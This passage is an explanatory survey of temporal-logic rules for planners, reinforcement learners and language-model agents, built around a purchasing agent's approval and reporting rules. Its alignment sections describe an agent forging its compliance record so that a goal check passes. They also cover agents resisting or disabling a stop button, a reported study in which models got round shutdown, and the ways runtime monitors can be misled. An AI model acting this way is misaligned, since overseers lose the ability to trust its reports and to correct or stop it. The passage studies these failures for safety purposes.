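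Percassi and Gerevini (2019), in *On Compiling Away PDDL3 Soft Trajectory Constraints without Using Automata*, handle the PDDL3 operators that involve no numbers with at most two extra fluents per preference. For "sometime-before *paid* *approved*", one fluent serves the same purpose as *once_approved*, and the other, *violated*, is the opposite of *ok*. For "sometime-after", *violated* becomes true when an action leaves the first condition true and the second false, and becomes false again when the second condition comes true. The collect action then requires *violated* to be false, and the forgo action requires it to be true.

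Percassi and Gerevini ran seven ordinary planners on compiled versions of 100 competition problems and compared them with LPRPG-P, a specialised planner. On a quality score out of 100, five of the seven beat LPRPG-P, which scored 69.8, and the best scored 78.5. In one of the five domains, however, LPRPG-P scored 18.7 out of 20, while the best of the others scored 9.7. Percassi and Gerevini attribute this to the many plain soft goals in that domain, since Keyder and Geffner's encoding sometimes makes the search harder. None of the problems contained a "sometime-after" preference, the PDDL3 pattern closest to the reporting rule, so the results don't show how the method performs on it.

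They also found optimal plans for more problems than Wright and colleagues had, for example 57% against 25% in a storage domain with the same uninformed search. This comparison is loose because the two teams made the problems easier by keeping different random samples of the preferences. Percassi and Gerevini had to draw their own because the earlier samples were not available.

### What a weight means

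A weight is the most a planner will spend to keep a rule. It is meaningful only relative to the other costs in the metric. If the office counted its costs in cents instead of euros but left the weight at 10, the agent would skip any approval that cost more than ten cents.

Wright and colleagues ran into this problem in a domain with no hard goals. The penalties were so low compared with the cost of the actions that the best plan was to do nothing and break the preferences. They multiplied the penalties by ten, but in some cases that was still not enough. In the storage domain, where the weights were high enough, optimal plans satisfied over 99% of the preferences with penalties and about half without them, counting only the problems that the planner solved.

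The lowest-cost plan also depends on whether a weight applies to a whole rule or to each case the rule covers. Suppose the office wants a new approval for each of five payments, and each approval costs 3. If a single preference of weight 10 covers the whole rule, getting all five approvals costs 15, while violating the rule costs 10 however many approvals are skipped. The lowest-cost plan therefore gets no approvals. If each payment has its own preference of weight 10, skipping an approval saves 3 but costs 10, so the lowest-cost plan gets all five.

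Weights also add up across different rules. If a planner has to break either the approval rule, with weight 10, or eleven minor preferences with weight 1 each, it breaks the approval rule. To put one rule before all others, an author has to give it a weight larger than the total penalty a plan could avoid by breaking it. A planner that minimises the total penalty then breaks the rule only when no valid plan keeps it. A hard requirement differs only in that case, where the planner returns no plan.

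### Rewards that depend on history

Unlike a planner, a reinforcement learning agent usually has no model of what its actions do. It learns by trial and error from a reward, a number it receives after each action, and looks for a policy with the highest expected sum of rewards. Usually a reward *t* steps away is multiplied by γᵗ, where the discount factor γ is between 0 and 1, so later rewards count for less.

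Most learning algorithms assume that the reward is Markovian, meaning it depends only on the current state, the action and the next state. Suppose the purchasing agent works through a website, and the state consists of the open page and the account balance. The payment page looks the same whether or not a manager has approved the purchase, so no reward on these states can penalise only the unapproved payments.

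As in planning, the solution is to add memory to the state. A reward machine is a finite automaton that determines the reward from what has happened so far. Subramani, Williams and colleagues (2023), in *On the Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning*, define it by a set of machine states, a start state, a rule for the next machine state, a rule for the reward at each move, and a discount factor. One step of learning goes as follows:

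1. The environment is in state *s* and the machine is in state *u*. The agent chooses an action on the basis of the pair (*s*, *u*).
2. The environment moves to a new state *s*′.
3. The labelling function determines which propositions are true at this step.
4. The machine reads them, moves to *u*′ and pays out the reward for that move.
5. The learning algorithm updates its estimates from (*s*, *u*), the action, the reward and (*s*′, *u*′), as it would with any Markovian reward.

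The machine state contains everything about the past that affects the reward, so the reward depends only on the current pair and what happens next. The program keeps track of only the current pair, so it never has to list them all. The method depends on correct labels, because a wrong one can put the machine in the wrong state for the rest of the run.

A reward machine for the purchasing agent could give a reward of −10 for each payment before the first approval. It could also give −5 when a payment makes a report to the accounts department due, and +5 when the agent makes that report. Each cell in the table gives the next state and the reward.

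| Current state | *a* | *p* | *r* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unapproved | Approved, 0 | Unapproved and owing, −15 | Unapproved, 0 |
| Approved | Approved, 0 | Approved and owing, −5 | Approved, 0 |
| Unapproved and owing | Approved and owing, 0 | Unapproved and owing, −10 | Unapproved, +5 |
| Approved and owing | Approved and owing, 0 | Approved and owing, 0 | Approved, +5 |

Without discounting, the rewards of *a-p-r* add up to 0 and those of *p-a-r* to −10. A run that stops after *a-p* gets −5.

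The automaton in the previous section had a single Violation state that it could never leave. If the reward depended only on whether that automaton accepts, an agent that had paid too early would gain nothing by reporting the payment. This machine tracks the obligation that remains after a violation, so the agent still gains by reporting.

The 5 for a report has to refund an earlier loss of 5, because otherwise the agent could collect rewards forever by buying and reporting things nobody needs. Wright and colleagues' refunds follow the same principle, which reinforcement-learning researchers call potential-based reward shaping. The machine also gives 0 to an agent that does nothing, so the agent needs a separate reward for obtaining the supplies.

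Since a learning agent maximises its expected total reward, the size of the penalty also determines which risks it takes. Suppose that checking for approval reduces the reward by 2, and that without the check one payment in ten turns out to be unapproved. With a penalty of 10, skipping the check reduces the reward by 1 on average, so the best policy skips it. If the penalty were above 20, the best policy would check.

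### What discounting changes

Suppose the only reward is 1 at the moment when the agent has completed an order according to the rules. One supplier confirms an order after two steps in 90% of cases and otherwise never. Another always confirms, but only after ten steps, so it gives the higher probability of completing the order. With a discount factor of γ = 0.95, the first is worth 0.9 × 0.95² ≈ 0.81 and the second 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60, so the best policy uses the first. With γ = 0.99, the values are about 0.88 and 0.90, and the second supplier is better. The agent's choice of supplier therefore depends on γ, which the designer may have chosen to make learning stable.

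Discounting also reduces later penalties. With γ = 0.95, a penalty of 10 incurred after 50 steps counts for less than 1 at the start, so the agent has little reason to avoid a late violation.

*DeepLTL* (Jackermeier and Abate, 2025) discusses a remedy called eventual discounting. The agent gets a reward of 1 each time the automaton for the formula visits an accepting state. The discount factor γ applies per visit, not per step, so the time between visits does not matter. The policy that maximises this reward has a probability of satisfying the formula that is at most 2 ln(1/γ) × *O* below the best possible, where *O* is the largest number of accepting visits that any policy makes on average in runs that fail. For γ = 0.99 and *O* = 1, the gap is at most about two percentage points.

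The disadvantage is that speed no longer counts. For "eventually file the report", a policy that takes a thousand steps scores as well as one that files it immediately. Jackermeier and Abate consider efficiency important in practice, so they discount every step in their learner and accept that the resulting policy may not be the most likely to satisfy the formula.

### What no learner can guarantee

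The formulas in reinforcement learning often describe runs that never end, and for these there is a limit that no choice of reward can remove. Yang, Littman and Carbin (2021), in *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives*, asked when a learner can give a "probably approximately correct" (PAC) guarantee. The user picks a margin ε and a failure probability δ. After a finite number of trials, the learner must, with probability at least 1 − δ, output a policy whose probability of satisfying the formula is within ε of the best possible. The number of trials may depend on ε, δ and the numbers of states and actions, but not on the environment's unknown transition probabilities.

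Their central example has two possible environments. For the purchasing agent, the equivalent would be a supplier's website with two buttons. Pressing one completes the order with a small probability *p*, and pressing the other permanently locks the account with the same probability. Otherwise nothing happens, and the agent can press again. The good button is on the left in one environment and on the right in the other. The requirement is that the order is eventually completed. Pressing the good button forever meets it with probability 1, and pressing the bad one forever meets it with probability 0.

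The agent cannot tell the buttons apart until something happens. The chance of seeing anything happen in *N* presses is 1 − (1 − *p*)ᴺ. For a thousand presses, that chance is about 63% if *p* = 0.001 and about 0.1% if *p* = 0.000001. For any number of presses fixed in advance, there is a *p* so small that the agent will almost certainly have to guess.

The problem arises because the run has no end. Suppose the order had to go through within 20 presses. With *p* = 0.000001, the good button would succeed in only about one run in 50,000, so choosing the wrong button would barely lower the chance of success. Over an infinite run, the same *p* makes the difference between certain success and certain failure.

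Yang and colleagues prove that a PAC guarantee is possible for a formula if and only if there is some number of steps *H* after which its truth is settled for every trace. "No payment in the first ten steps" is such a formula. The approval rule and the reporting rule are not, because an agent that has done nothing for *H* steps can still break either of them later. But if every run stops within a known number of steps, every formula is settled by then, so a guarantee is possible. Guarantees are therefore much easier to get for an office errand with a time limit than for a purchasing service that runs for years.

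*A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning* (2021), by Alur, Bansal and colleagues, shows a related result, that LTL specifications are not robust and that no method can robustly translate them into discounted rewards. The rule "never lock the account" shows why. If the chance of a lock is zero at each step, the agent satisfies the rule with probability 1. If the chance is one in a million at each step, a lock is certain to happen eventually, so the probability is 0. Discounted rewards hardly change between the two cases.

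Existing translations from LTL to rewards depend on parameters, such as a discount factor that must be close enough to 1. How close depends on transition probabilities that the learner does not know. *Computably Continuous Reinforcement-Learning Objectives are PAC-learnable* (2023) describes these translated objectives as proxies that match the formula only in a limit the parameters never reach.

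The guarantee can be restored if the learner knows which transitions are possible, even if it does not know how likely they are. Alur and colleagues mention a PAC algorithm for LTL that assumes this knowledge. In the example, such a learner would know, without pressing either button, which one can complete the order. Alur and colleagues also note that existing algorithms work well in practice, perhaps because real environments have structure that the worst cases lack. The theorem means that good results in training do not prove that an agent will behave well over an unlimited run, though a given agent will not necessarily fail.

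### Learning to follow new formulas

The methods so far train an agent for one formula. Jackermeier and Abate's DeepLTL trains a single policy that can follow formulas it wasn't trained on. It uses automata for infinite traces and represents the remaining task as a reach-avoid sequence, a list of steps that each give something to achieve and something to avoid meanwhile. For an agent that has to buy something and obey both rules, the sequence starts with "reach *a*, avoid *p*", followed by "reach *p*" and "reach *r*".

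In training, the program generates random sequences of this kind and rewards the agent for completing them. The agent learns a policy, along with an estimate of how well it can expect to do on any given sequence from any given state. When a user supplies a formula, the program does the following:

1. It builds the automaton for the formula.
2. It searches the automaton for paths from the current state to an accepting state that the run can keep revisiting, and turns each path into a reach-avoid sequence.
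3. It picks the sequence with the highest estimate and lets the policy follow it.
4. When the automaton changes state, it repeats the choice.

Choosing among whole sequences matters when a formula can be satisfied in several ways. In one of Jackermeier and Abate's examples, an agent moving among coloured regions must reach either green or yellow without touching blue. The agent should head for yellow, because the way to green is riskier. Many earlier methods solve one subtask at a time and cannot plan this way, and most cannot handle endless tasks, such as visiting blue and green repeatedly.

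Jackermeier and Abate report that, in several discrete and continuous environments, DeepLTL was more likely than existing methods to satisfy the formula and needed fewer steps to do so. These are measurements on particular tasks, so they do not conflict with Yang and colleagues' theorem.

### Which objectives each language can state

Reward machines and temporal formulas can both express objectives that an ordinary reward can't, but neither can express everything the other can. Subramani and colleagues compared 17 ways of stating an objective, each of which ranks the policies in an environment from best to worst, for example by expected reward or by the probability of satisfying a formula. One way is at least as expressive as another if, in every environment, it can produce every ranking that the other can. They compared whole rankings and not just the best policies because training often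 stops short of the best policy, and a correct ranking is then a better guide than knowing only which policy is best.

An LTL objective cannot express some rankings that a reward machine can. Suppose nothing in the office is random and there are three agents. The first gets approval, pays and reports, the second pays without approval but reports, and the third pays without approval and doesn't report. The office ranks them in that order. Each agent produces a single run, and a formula is either true or false of that run, so it can sort the agents into at most two groups. The reward machine above gives them 0, −10 and −15 without discounting, and a discount factor close to 1 keeps them in the same order.

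A reward machine with discounting cannot express some rankings that LTL can. Suppose an agent must file one report and does so with probability *q* at each step. If *q* is above 0, it eventually files the report with probability 1, and if *q* = 0, it never does. The formula F *r* therefore ranks all policies with *q* above 0 equally and the policy with *q* = 0 below them. The expected discounted reward changes continuously with *q*, so if it is the same for every *q* above 0, it is also the same at *q* = 0, and that policy cannot rank lower.

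Subramani and colleagues prove that five of the 17 formalisms each express a task that the other four cannot. The five are LTL, reward machines, average reward over an infinite run, ordinary rewards with an added term that depends on the policy's choice of actions, and a nonlinear function of the expected total reward. Some of the 17, such as a direct ranking of all the policies, can express everything that the others can, but Subramani and colleagues suspect that these cannot be optimised efficiently in general.

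Many methods that learn a reward from human judgements assign a number to each transition separately. If the state does not record whether approval was given, such a reward cannot express the rule that approval must come first, however many judgements people provide.

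## Preferences over histories and the record an agent could alter

Researchers in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems do what people intend, have argued about final states and trajectories for reasons of their own. They want to know what a very capable agent would aim for, and whether people could still switch it off. They usually call a trajectory a history. An agent has preferences over future states if it compares plans only by the situation each plan leaves behind. It has preferences over histories if the course of the plan can also affect its choice. (A history may even include the agent's own reasoning, which outsiders cannot label directly.)

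### What consistent choices prove

Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017) argues for consistent preferences with the example of a person who prefers onion pizza to pineapple, pineapple to mushroom, and mushroom to onion. The person has a slice of mushroom pizza, pays a cent to swap it for pineapple, then accepts free swaps from pineapple to onion and from onion to mushroom. The person ends up with mushroom again and one cent less. Philosophers call such a series of trades a money pump.

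No set of scores fits these preferences, because onion would have to score higher than pineapple, pineapple higher than mushroom, and mushroom higher than onion. *Coherence theorems*, an entry in the online reference work Arbital, describes the general form of such results: an agent whose beliefs or behaviour are not consistent in some particular way suffers some particular penalty. People have concluded from such results that a sufficiently capable agent will act as if it maximised the expected value of a utility function, which gives each outcome a score. Many therefore expect such an agent to protect itself and gather resources, since both help bring about almost any outcome.

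The pizza story assumes that the person cares only about which pizza they end up with. Steven Byrnes imagines a customer who doesn't care about pizza and enjoys making the waiter run back and forth to the kitchen. The trades are the same, but this customer has bought some cheap entertainment. AI Impacts, a research group, makes a similar point with an airline that claims to have money-pumped an unworried customer by selling them a round trip. The customer ends up back home with less money, but has lost nothing overall if they wanted the journey.

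Rohin Shah generalised the point in 2018. His construction gives any agent a score of 1 at each step where it takes the action it would in fact take after that history, and 0 at every other step. Suppose a purchasing agent always pays, then gets approval, then reports. The run *p-a-r* scores 3 and every other run of three events scores at most 2, so the agent maximises its score. The same construction works for an agent that obeys both rules and for a robot that only twitches. If runs can differ in length, the construction needs a change, because an agent might lose 1 by departing from its habit once and gain more by staying in operation longer. Setting the score to 0 at every step after the first departure prevents this.

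So the claim that an agent maximises some utility function over histories rules out no behaviour. A particular formula does rule some out; the approval rule, for example, excludes *p-a-r*. Preferences over histories are therefore useful for telling an agent what to do, but we cannot use them to predict its behaviour until someone specifies which histories it prefers.

Yudkowsky later answered that Shah had missed the point. He argued that training usually scores agents on later outcomes, so it would remove a preference for running in circles, which leads to worse results. Byrnes agrees that this is a good reason to expect outcome-focused agents, but he notes that it is a premise about how people train AI systems, not a consequence of any theorem. By default, he strongly expects powerful AIs to care almost exclusively about outcomes, but he thinks the absence of a proof leaves room for designs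 that don't.

### Ending up in control and remaining in control

Byrnes proposed such a design in 2021. He wanted a corrigible AI, one that lets people switch it off or change its goals. A corrigible AI doesn't disable its off switch and repairs the switch if it breaks, but it also doesn't press the switch itself or talk people into pressing it. Byrnes suspected that no agent with preferences purely about future states could be corrigible, because whether people can turn an AI off whenever they want depends on what happens along the way.

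Byrnes sketches an AI that makes paperclips. It scores each plan on how well the plan fits the idea "there will be lots of paperclips" and on how well it fits "the humans will remain in control", and it chooses plans by the combined score. The number of paperclips is a fact about the future state, but whether humans remain in control also depends on what happens along the way. Byrnes contrasts this with "the humans will ultimately wind up in control", which a plan could achieve by disempowering people now and giving them back their power much later.

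With *control* as an atomic proposition, the two phrases become

- F(*last* ∧ *control*) for "humans end up in control";
- G *control* for "humans remain in control".

A run in which people lose control at step 3 and regain it at step 10, the last step, satisfies the F formula and violates the G formula. The F formula must include *last*, because F *control* alone is true if people are in control when the run starts.

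Byrnes proposed an AI that would learn the idea of humans remaining in control much as people learn what "going to the football game" means, and would judge plans by how well they match it. He did not propose giving it a formula, and he says that nobody knows how to write such concepts down mathematically. In temporal logic, the operator G easily expresses "always", but how to define the labelling function for *control* is unsolved.

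Critics raised several objections, including that the part of the AI that makes effective plans would learn to fool whatever part recognises corrigible plans. Byrnes replied with the example of Sally, who wants to save the rainforest. She judges her plans by her own idea of saving the rainforest, so she would refuse a machine that merely made her believe she had succeeded. He conceded that Sally and a colleague with the same aim could still disagree sharply about unusual cases, and that an AI's concept could break down in the same way.

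Another critic wanted a mathematical version of the proposal, at least for a toy environment, since earlier researchers had tried hard to define corrigibility and failed. Byrnes answered that he was rebutting the claim that this line of research is doomed and had no finished plan to offer. He later became somewhat more sceptical of it. The 2015 paper by Nate Soares and colleagues that framed the problem defines its utility function over an action, an observation and a second action, which is the complete history of its small scenario. This weakens Byrnes's diagnosis, because a restriction to future states cannot be the only reason earlier attempts failed.

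### The logbook

One commenter on Byrnes's proposal doubted the distinction between states and histories because states contain records. If a logbook recorded every event as it happened, an agent could replace its preference over histories with a preference over the logbook's final contents, which are part of the final state. The commenter noted that this works only if the record is accurate, but thought the real world contains too many records for anyone to alter them all consistently and in secret.

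Byrnes argued that if the agent can hack the logbook, it will, and it will then behave like any agent pursuing a future state. If instead the logbook is perfect and nobody can breach it, he thinks it is more helpful to describe the agent as having preferences over histories, with the logbook as a detail of how its designers gave it those preferences. He also set aside a more extreme version of the objection. Since the laws of physics are reversible in time, the exact state of the universe in 2050 fixes everything that came before, so any ranking of histories is also a ranking of states in 2050. But that ranking would depend on the positions of individual atoms, and the agent would not act like one trying to bring about some future.

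The logbook resembles the extra fluents that compilation adds to a planning problem, though this comparison is an inference, since neither Byrnes nor the commenter mentions planners. The fluent *ok* is a logbook with a single entry, and like the logbook it turns a condition on the whole run into a condition on the last state. In a compiled problem, *ok* corresponds to Byrnes's perfect logbook because no ordinary action can write to it. If the office keeps the value in a spreadsheet that the purchasing agent can open, *ok* corresponds to the logbook that the agent can hack.

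### Adding an action that edits the record

The purchasing agent now has a fourth action, edit (*e*), which makes *ok* true and *unreported* false. The compiled goal is still *paid* ∧ *ok* ∧ ¬*unreported*. The table shows a run in which the agent pays first and edits the record at the end.

| Event | *paid* | *once_approved* | *ok* | *unreported* | Goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| start | false | false | true | false | false |
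| *p* | true | false | false | true | false |
| *a* | true | true | false | true | false |
| *r* | true | true | false | false | false |
| *e* | true | true | true | false | true |

Once the agent has edited the record, *p-a-r* satisfies the goal, even though its trace, {*p*}, {*a*}, {*r*}, { }, still violates the approval rule H(*p* → O *a*). The goal no longer matches the formula because the edit changes the added fluents without following their update rules.

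The agent can reach the goal without the approval or the report. Paying and then editing the record takes two actions, while the shortest honest plan, *a-p-r*, takes three. A planner that looks for the shortest plan will return the forgery, even with no intent to deceive, because the goal describes the record and forgery is the quickest way to produce that record.

Making the rule a preference, with a penalty for breaking it, doesn't help. If an approval costs 3, as in the previous section, and editing the record costs 1, the honest plan still costs 5. The plan that makes the payment, edits the record and is then scored as if it had kept the rule costs 2. Raising the penalty from 10 to 1,000 changes neither total, because neither plan incurs it.

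An agent could also edit the record before the payment. If edit makes *once_approved* true instead, then *ok* never becomes false in the run *e-p-r*, because *once_approved* is already true when the update rule checks for an approval. A program that checks the record before each payment would allow this payment, though it would block one whose approval the agent planned to forge afterwards.

One repair is to add a fluent *edited*, which edit makes true, and require that it be false at the end, but this works only if edit cannot also reset *edited*. However many fluents an author adds to monitor the others, there must be at least one that the agent cannot change. In an office, this depends on permissions. The bank keeps its own list of payments with their times, and the mail server records when the manager's approval arrived. If the final check uses those two records instead of the spreadsheet,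 editing the spreadsheet gains the agent nothing. This is the commenter's point about the number of records in the world, but extra records help only if the check uses them.

A planner can also apply the formula to the plan itself, as Bacchus and Kabanza's TLPlan does. The planner then finds that the payment comes first, whatever a later action writes in the spreadsheet. Byrnes's AI would judge its plans this way too, so a plan to take control from people and then falsify the evidence would score badly on "the humans will remain in control". He uses this argument against the worry that the AI might rewrite its own program to stop being corrigible, since any plan to do so would get a low score. He admits that the argument doesn't cover an AI that does this by accident.

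### The rule for an off switch

Suppose the office gives the purchasing agent a stop button. With *press* for "somebody presses the button" and *off* for "the agent is off", the natural rule is

G(*press* → X *off*),

meaning that whenever somebody presses the button, the agent is off at the next step. A finite trace has to include at least one step after the press, or X *off* is false.

A run in which nobody presses the button satisfies this formula, even if the agent has locked the door to the room where the button is. The reporting rule, G(*p* → F *r*), has the same form, so an agent can satisfy it by never paying. That does not undermine the reporting rule, because a payment that never happens needs no report, but locking the door defeats the purpose of the off-switch rule.

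An agent that gains from staying on will try to stay on. Suppose a completed order is worth 10 to the agent, the manager would stop the run before completion with probability 0.3, and disabling the stop button reduces the agent's payoff by 1. Leaving the button alone is worth 0.7 × 10 = 7, and disabling it is worth 10 − 1 = 9. The agent is certain to obey the formula either way, so the formula gives it no reason to leave the button alone.

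Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, quotes three requirements from the philosopher Elliott Thornley. The agent should shut down when somebody presses the button, should not try to prevent or cause the press, and should otherwise pursue its goals competently. The formula covers only the first requirement. Thornley also proved a theorem about agents that can make a press more or less likely. Under six assumptions, such an agent will reliably try to prevent the press if it prefers what it expects to happen without one, and will reliably try to cause the press if it has the opposite preference, so it avoids both only if it is exactly indifferent.

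One of the six assumptions is that the agent doesn't care about its own attempts to manipulate the button, only about their results. This rules out a preference over histories like the one expressed by the formula G ¬*block*, where *block* is true whenever the agent interferes with the button. Thorstad objects to this assumption of the theorem. He argues that an agent that respects people's wishes will distinguish a history in which someone asked it to stop and it complied from one in which someone asked and it resisted, even if everything afterwards is the same. He compares such an agent to his dog, which prefers to eat what it finds on a walk but drops it when told to. A request to stop also suggests that carrying on may be more harmful than the agent believed.

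Thornley doubts that training can reliably make an agent averse to resisting shutdown, partly because "resisting shutdown" is so hard to define. An agent that avoids an early shutdown by manipulating its user is resisting, whereas one that avoids it by doing good work is not, yet nobody presses the button in either run. The agent prevented a press only if somebody would otherwise have pressed the button, and establishing that requires comparing the run with others.

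### Preferences only between trajectories of equal length

Thornley proposes training agents to have preferences between many pairs of trajectories of the same length, but none between trajectories of different lengths. A trajectory's length is the number of steps before the agent shuts down. He calls this Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories (POST). In his sense, an agent prefers one option to another if it always chooses the first, and lacks a preference if it chooses between them at random.

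Such an agent might prefer a long run with two paperclips to a long run with one, and have no preference between a short run with one and either long run. As with the pizzas, no set of scores fits, because the short run would need the same score as two runs with different scores. A formula can't express this pattern either, since it sorts runs into those that satisfy it and those that don't. Agents with incomplete preferences can be money-pumped too, so one might expect a capable agent to complete its preferences. Thornley replies that an agent can avoid money pumps by making a plan and sticking to it, and that this is enough for his purposes even if some philosophers call it irrational.

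A random choice between resisting and allowing shutdown would be no use to anyone. Thornley's argument that POST-agents won't make one goes roughly as follows:

1. A competent agent is never certain how long it will run. Whatever it does, it gives every possible length some probability, so resisting only shifts probability from short runs to long ones.
2. An agent that lacks a preference between outcomes won't pay to make one of them more likely. Someone with no preference among the ice cream flavours on a prize wheel won't bribe the seller to bias the spin.
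3. Resisting shutdown nearly always costs something, such as time or computing power that the agent could have spent on its goals.
4. The agent therefore doesn't resist.

Thornley illustrates this with an agent that cares only about paperclips and can spend one paperclip's worth of effort on resisting:

| Choice | Run of one step | Run of two steps | Expected paperclips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allow shutdown | 1 paperclip, probability 0.9 | 3 paperclips, probability 0.1 | 1.2 |
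| Resist shutdown | 0 paperclips, probability 0.1 | 2 paperclips, probability 0.9 | 1.8 |

An agent that maximises expected paperclips resists shutdown. A POST-agent compares the choices one trajectory length at a time, finds that allowing shutdown gives one more paperclip at either length, and allows it. This doesn't require the agent to have good goals, so Thornley offers POST as a further line of defence in case training fails to make agents fully aligned or reliably averse to resisting shutdown.

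Thornley discusses two cases in which an agent might still block or resist shutdown. A paperclip maker might build its factory on top of the only off button because the site is convenient. He recommends having several ways to shut the agent down, so that it is unlikely to block them all by chance. The agent might also take staying on after resisting as evidence that it is powerful and can expect to make more paperclips if it runs for a long time. Resisting then looks better in a long run and worse in a short one, so the argument no longer applies. Thornley expects such agents to put very little effort into resisting, and so to be unlikely to succeed.

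Thorstad's main objection is that neutrality about length makes agents less useful. He describes experiments by Cullen and colleagues (2026), who trained agents in small grid worlds to collect coins and to choose evenly among the available lengths. The agents scored close to the maximum on both measures, but the measure of usefulness compares an agent only with the best result for the length it got. In Thorstad's example, a game lasts two steps unless the agent presses a button that adds three more. Ordinary agents often learn to press it, because the extra steps bring both coins within reach, while the neutral agent presses it only half the time. If the short game offered 1 coin and the long one 100, the neutral agent would average 50.5 coins and still count as maximally useful. Thorstad compares this reasoning to that of a man who decides that, whether or not he goes to jail, he will be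 better off if he hasn't paid his taxes. The man ignores how paying affects his chance of going to jail, as the agent ignores how its choices affect the length of the game. Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that their measure differs from usefulness in the ordinary sense.

Agents that choose under uncertainty have a different drawback. They would not act at random, but they would not spend anything to keep themselves running. A purchasing agent with POST would let its access to the supplier's website lapse if renewing it would only prolong the run, even with orders still waiting.

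Whether POST is worth that drawback depends on how likely agents are to resist shutdown without it. Thorstad thinks the evidence that they would resist is thin. In the most thorough study he found, Schlatter and colleagues gave 13 models a series of maths problems and told them partway through that asking for the next problem would shut them down. The three most capable models, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4, got round the shutdown in 88% to 95% of runs. An instruction to comply cut this to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Researchers at Google DeepMind then found that telling three leading models exactly how to comply eliminated the resistance. Thorstad adds that nothing harmful was at stake in the task. This is a fair reason not to treat the study as proof of danger, but it leaves open what agents would do if they had more to lose.

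The training method also has a weakness involving records. Thornley gives agents less reward for repeatedly choosing the same length and hides their earlier choices from them, so the best they can do is choose at random. An agent that could keep notes between runs could instead alternate between long and short, and would earn the full reward without learning to choose at random.

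## Checking and enforcing formulas on language-model agents

A language-model agent works by writing text, including messages to people and tool calls, which are structured requests such as "pay 240 euros for order 17". The program around the model carries out each call and adds the result to the text that the model reads before it writes again. Nobody can predict exactly what such an agent will do next, so researchers check formulas against what it has done so far. They can do this after the run, by auditing its log, or during the run, while there is still time to stop a call.

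During a run, each step goes as follows:

1. The agent proposes a tool call or writes a message.
2. The labelling function assigns propositions to this step. For *p*, it may only have to look at the name of the tool. For *a*, it may have to read an email from the manager.
3. A monitor, a program that reads the trace as it grows, updates its evaluation of each formula and gives a verdict.
4. Depending on the verdict, the program lets the call through, blocks it, warns the agent or alerts a person.

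The monitors in this section read messages, tool calls and tool results, and one also looks up facts in the tools' databases. None reads the model's internal state.

### Three verdicts

For a run in progress, researchers use a three-valued version of LTL called LTL₃, which gives one of these verdicts at each step:

- **satisfied**, if the formula is true however the run continues;
- **violated**, if the formula is false however the run continues;
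- **undecided**, if some continuations make it true and others make it false.

The approval rule, ¬*p* W *a*, starts undecided. It becomes permanently satisfied if an approval comes first and permanently violated if a payment comes first.

The reporting rule, G(*p* → F *r*), stays undecided while the agent is running. Because it is a liveness property, it can still come true whatever has happened so far, but it would be false if the agent made another payment and never reported it. An agent that has reported every payment therefore gets the same verdict as one that has made five payments and reported none. The verdict can change only if the rule includes a deadline or the run ends.

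### Progression, step by step

A monitor can be an automaton that moves from state to state as events arrive. The alternative is formula progression, which Bacchus and Kabanza used in TLPlan to discard partial plans. After each step, the program rewrites the formula into another one that the rest of the run has to satisfy. A proposition becomes true or false depending on whether it holds at the current step, and the temporal operators follow these rules, where prg stands for "progress":

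- prg(X φ) = φ
- prg(F φ) = prg(φ) ∨ F φ
- prg(G φ) = prg(φ) ∧ G φ
- prg(φ W ψ) = prg(ψ) ∨ (prg(φ) ∧ (φ W ψ)), and likewise for U

If the result simplifies to true, the formula is satisfied. If it simplifies to false, the formula is violated. Otherwise it is undecided.

Take the run *a-p-r-p*. At step 0 the approval makes prg(*a*) true, so the whole approval rule becomes true and the monitor has nothing more to check for it. The reporting rule takes more work. At step 1 the agent pays, so *p* is true and *r* is false:

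prg(*p* → F *r*) = ¬true ∨ (false ∨ F *r*) = F *r*

The rule for G adds the original formula again, so the remaining requirement is F *r* ∧ G(*p* → F *r*). This means a report is due and the original formula still applies.

| Step | Event | What remains of ¬*p* W *a* | What remains of G(*p* → F *r*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | *a* | true (satisfied) | G(*p* → F *r*) |
| 1 | *p* | true | F *r* ∧ G(*p* → F *r*) |
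| 2 | *r* | true | G(*p* → F *r*) |
| 3 | *p* | true | F *r* ∧ G(*p* → F *r*) |

In the trace *p-a-r*, the approval rule becomes false ∨ (false ∧ (¬*p* W *a*)) at the first step. This formula is false, so the monitor reports a violation immediately.

The verdict on the reporting rule is undecided in all four rows, but the remaining formula shows when a report is due. It holds the same information as the fluent *unreported*. If the run stops after step 3, F *r* can no longer come true, so the run breaks the rule.

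Progression can miss a verdict. Suppose a specification mistakenly combines F *p* and G ¬*p*, so that the agent must pay at some point and must never pay. No run can satisfy both, so the correct verdict is "violated" from the start. But progression leaves F *p* ∧ G ¬*p* unchanged after a step without a payment, so the monitor reports a violation only when a payment occurs.

### TRAC and the perfect labeller

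In *Formal Methods Meet LLMs*, Alamdari, Klassen and McIlraith (2026) use progression to build a family of monitors called TRAC (Temporal Rule Assessment and Compliance). They chose progression over automata because it keeps every rule as a separate, readable formula. An operator can add or remove a rule without building a new automaton, and the monitor can support its verdict by listing the steps that changed a formula.

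A theorem shows that TRAC is sound. If it reports a violation, no continuation of the run can satisfy the formula, and if it reports that the formula is satisfied, no continuation can violate it. The theorem assumes that the labeller never assigns a wrong proposition or omits a relevant one. If a labeller mistakes "I'll look at this tomorrow" for an approval, TRAC reports the approval rule as satisfied at that step, and no later payment can change the verdict.

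Because a single wrong label can settle the verdict for the rest of a run, Alamdari and colleagues also made a version that restores the original formula after every final verdict. This lets the monitor count repeated violations, but it changes the meaning of some formulas. In *a-p-r*, the approval satisfies ¬*p* W *a*, so the monitor restarts with the same formula and then counts the payment as a violation. An author can avoid this by writing the rule as G(*p* → *approved*), where *approved* is a proposition that the labeller keeps true after the first approval. A run can violate this formula but never satisfy it early, so only violations restart the monitor.

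### Language models as judges

The simplest alternative to a monitor is to give a language model the log and the rules in English and ask it to find the violations. Alamdari and colleagues compared this with TRAC on logs from three environments:

- **Trucks**, a delivery problem from the fifth International Planning Competition. Its PDDL3 preferences, such as delivering one package before another, compile automatically into LTL.
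- **TextWorld**, a text game in which the agent cooks a meal. One rule is that the agent may take the knife only if it chops, slices or dices something within the next four steps.
- **ScienceWorld**, a text game with simple science experiments. One rule is that an agent that opens a door must go through it at the next step.

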